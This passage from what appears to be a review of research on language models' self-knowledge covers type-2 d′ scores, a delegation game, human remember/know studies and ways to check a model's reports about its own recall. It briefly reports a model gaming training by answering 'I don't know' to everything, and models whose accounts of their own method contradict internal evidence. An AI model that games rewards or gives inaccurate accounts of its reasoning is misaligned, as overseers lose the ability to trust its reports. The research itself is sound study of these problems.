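Meta-d′ requires a task with two possible answers, so it does not suit open questions. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, therefore use a simpler measure called type-2 d′. They ask a model a question and, in a separate conversation, ask whether it knows the answer. Then they calculate:

Type-2 d′ = z(share of yes when right) − z(share of yes when wrong)

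Gemini 3 Flash's results imply that it said yes to about 97% of the TriviaQA questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. Its type-2 d′ is therefore 1.88 − 1.20 = 0.68. Unlike the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, this measure does not adjust for accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Said yes | Judgment matched result | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
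| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 81.9% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 18.2% | 62.7% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 51.2% | 51.4% | 69.6% | 1.02 |

Gemini's judgments matched its results most often, but it was the worst of the three commercial models at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't. All three would have matched more often if they had answered "yes" every time. A model that is right on 93% of questions would match 93% of the time by always answering "yes", even with no self-knowledge.

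To improve self-knowledge, Park and colleagues make many copies of a model, each with small random changes to the weights. They test each copy on both kinds of question and shift the original model's weights toward those of the copies that scored well. A copy gets one point for a correct answer and one for correctly judging whether it can answer. When they rewarded only the judgments, the model at first learned to answer "I don't know" to everything, which made its judgments easy to get right.

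Some of the 3B model's improvement may reflect its higher accuracy. But a 1.5B model improved from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy stayed at about 42%, so accuracy cannot explain its gain.

Park and colleagues also compared their method with calibration training. On the 3B model, this training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 73.3% to 2.1%, but type-2 d′ rose only from 0.29 to 0.41. Like Model A, the model had mostly learned how often it was right rather than which of its answers were right.

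To test self-knowledge about new information, they trained the 1.5B model on half of the question-answer pairs in FictionalQA, the collection of invented facts. Its accuracy rose from 1.5% to 51.6%, but type-2 d′ stayed low, at 0.20. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that new knowledge does not bring self-knowledge. Training the model's self-knowledge on TriviaQA then raised type-2 d′ on the invented facts to 0.65.

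Park and colleagues conclude that the model was not relying on cue familiarity, because it could not have seen the invented facts before the experiment. But it saw half of the questions during the experiment. If the test included both halves, as an accuracy of about half suggests, the questions it had seen were also the ones it could answer. A model that said yes to any question it had seen would then have done well. Training the model on some questions without their answers, as in the blank trials that Schunn and colleagues used with people, would separate familiarity with a question from knowledge of its answer.

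### Answering or delegating

A model can produce confident statements just because they are common in similar text. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore tested models by their choices. In his Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on earlier questions. It then either answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should delegate them.

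Delegation could also depend on how hard a question looks. Ackerman adjusted for signs of difficulty, such as the subject, the question's length and human ratings, and measured how well a model's delegation choices matched its results on an earlier test. Many models showed some self-knowledge, but the highest correlation was only 0.3, where 1 is perfect. For models whose probabilities were available, he also measured how uncertain they had been between the options on the earlier test. That uncertainty predicted their choices better, with correlations of up to nearly 0.5.

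The models often used misleading cues to decide when to delegate. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, even though they were better than average at such questions. Some rarely delegated even to a teammate who was always right. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team do better than either member would have done alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. All the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better.

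In a second game, Ackerman told models that their previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to predict what it would normally say. For comparison, he also told models that their answer had been lost and asked them to choose again. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, in ways that guessing or picking an implausible option could not explain. But even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

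### Facts, reasoning and the form of the question

People can often tell at once whether they know a fact, but they may have to start on a reasoning problem before they can tell whether they will solve it. Ackerman compared factual questions from SimpleQA with science questions from GPQA, which he treated as tests of reasoning. His preliminary write-up, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know...?*, seemed to show the opposite pattern in models. By choosing which questions to answer, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy on GPQA, but only two did so on SimpleQA.

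GPQA is multiple-choice, while SimpleQA requires the model to produce an answer. Ackerman therefore made a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and a short-answer version of GPQA. Several models that had failed on the original SimpleQA succeeded on the multiple-choice version, and the GPQA questions became harder for models to judge in short-answer form. One explanation is that a multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so a model can judge whether it recognises an option.

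But accuracy gains also depend on things other than self-knowledge. A model that delegates too much or too little will gain less. Models also sometimes changed their answers between the earlier test and the game, which lowers accuracy more on short-answer questions because a guess is almost never right. When Ackerman instead measured how well choices agreed with earlier results, he found no significant difference between facts and reasoning (p = 0.32) or between the two formats (p = 0.08), though the second result is close enough to significance that the formats may still differ.

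The comparison also assumes that models reasoned about the GPQA questions. These have been public since 2023, so a model may have memorized some of the answers, and Ackerman did not check for this. Judging whether it knows a memorized science answer would be much like judging whether it knows any other fact.

Park and colleagues tested their trained models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that call for some reasoning. Training on trivia alone raised type-2 d′ on these questions for all three model sizes, but the best score was 0.53, about half of what the models reached on trivia. Fu and colleagues found that their model's judgment of 440 mathematics problems improved as it saw more of its own working, with AUROC rising from 0.60 with only the question to 0.91 with the full solution. So a model's judgment of a reasoning problem before any working may have little to do with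 whether it can solve the problem.

### Remembering and knowing

All of these experiments test whether a model has an answer, not where the answer comes from. Psychologists have asked people a similar question about source since the 1980s, using the remember/know procedure. After recognising a word from a list, participants say "remember" if they recall something about seeing it, such as a thought they had at the time, and "know" if they believe it was on the list but recall nothing about seeing it.

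"Remember" and "know" responses don't necessarily correspond to recollection and familiarity, because researchers have defined "know" in different ways, sometimes as certainty without details and sometimes as a mere feeling of familiarity. Participants may also answer "know" when they are guessing if they have no separate option for guesses.

Williams and Lindsay (2019), in *Different definitions of the nonrecollection-based response option(s)*, tested how much the definition matters. The 435 participants in their first experiment rated some words for pleasantness and checked others for the letter "a". Everyone later received the same definitions of "remember" and "guess". Between these, participants were offered "familiar", "know", a single option combining the two, or both as separate options, depending on their group.

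The groups recognised words equally well. But for words they had rated for pleasantness, participants chose "remember" more often when the middle option was "familiar" than when it combined knowing with familiarity. They chose "familiar" for about a tenth of these words and the combined option for about a fifth. Changing the definition of one response therefore changed how people used another, although their memory was apparently the same. Williams and Lindsay conclude that the procedure does not give a pure measure of the underlying processes. Their results fit better with a continuous scale of memory, which people divide according to the options they are given.

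### Did the model recall the answer or work it out?

An evaluator could ask a model whether it recalled an answer or worked it out. The evaluator would need to define the options clearly and include guessing and a mixture of recall and reasoning. Williams and Lindsay's results suggest that the evaluator should also try several wordings, because a report that changes with the wording is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

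The model's report would then have to match evidence other than its own account. Researchers who control the training data can train one copy of a model on a set of questions and answers, leave another copy untrained on them, and ask both whether they recalled their answers. Suppose the trained copy says "recalled" for 70% of its correct answers and the untrained copy does so for 60%. The untrained copy has nothing to recall, so most of these reports must come from how the questions look. The d′ between the copies is only 0.27, whereas it would be 1.81 if the untrained copy said "recalled" 10% of the time.

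Some experiments have checked models' reports against known training data. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented diaries of one to eight entries each, then asked for all of a person's entries in order. Small models produced a seemingly random number of entries, while larger ones, given enough training data, tended to produce the right number. The models had up to about 3 billion weights and had practised the task on other diarists. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger's model similarly learned to report which batch of training data a name came from. These results suggest that a model can learn to report some facts about what it has stored, but they don't show that it can tell whether it used a stored answer on a particular occasion.

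Researchers cannot settle that from training data alone either, because a model may work out an answer that it has also memorized. They could check the model's report against its behaviour. If the model reports that it worked out an answer, but gives the same answer after they change the problem to make that answer wrong, the report is doubtful. They could also use problems whose answers the model cannot have memorized, and invented facts that it cannot work out, so that they know the correct report in advance.

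Internal evidence can contradict a model's account of its method. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it gave the usual explanation of how people add, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. But the features they traced inside the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. Ackerman found a related problem in Claude Opus 4.1, whose explanations for delegating often contradicted one another.

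A single report may also be too coarse. On the AIME question about subsets, Claude Opus 4.5 could have truthfully said "I worked it out" about its count, but probably not about its final answer. An evaluator would have to ask about each step separately and check each report against the model's working.
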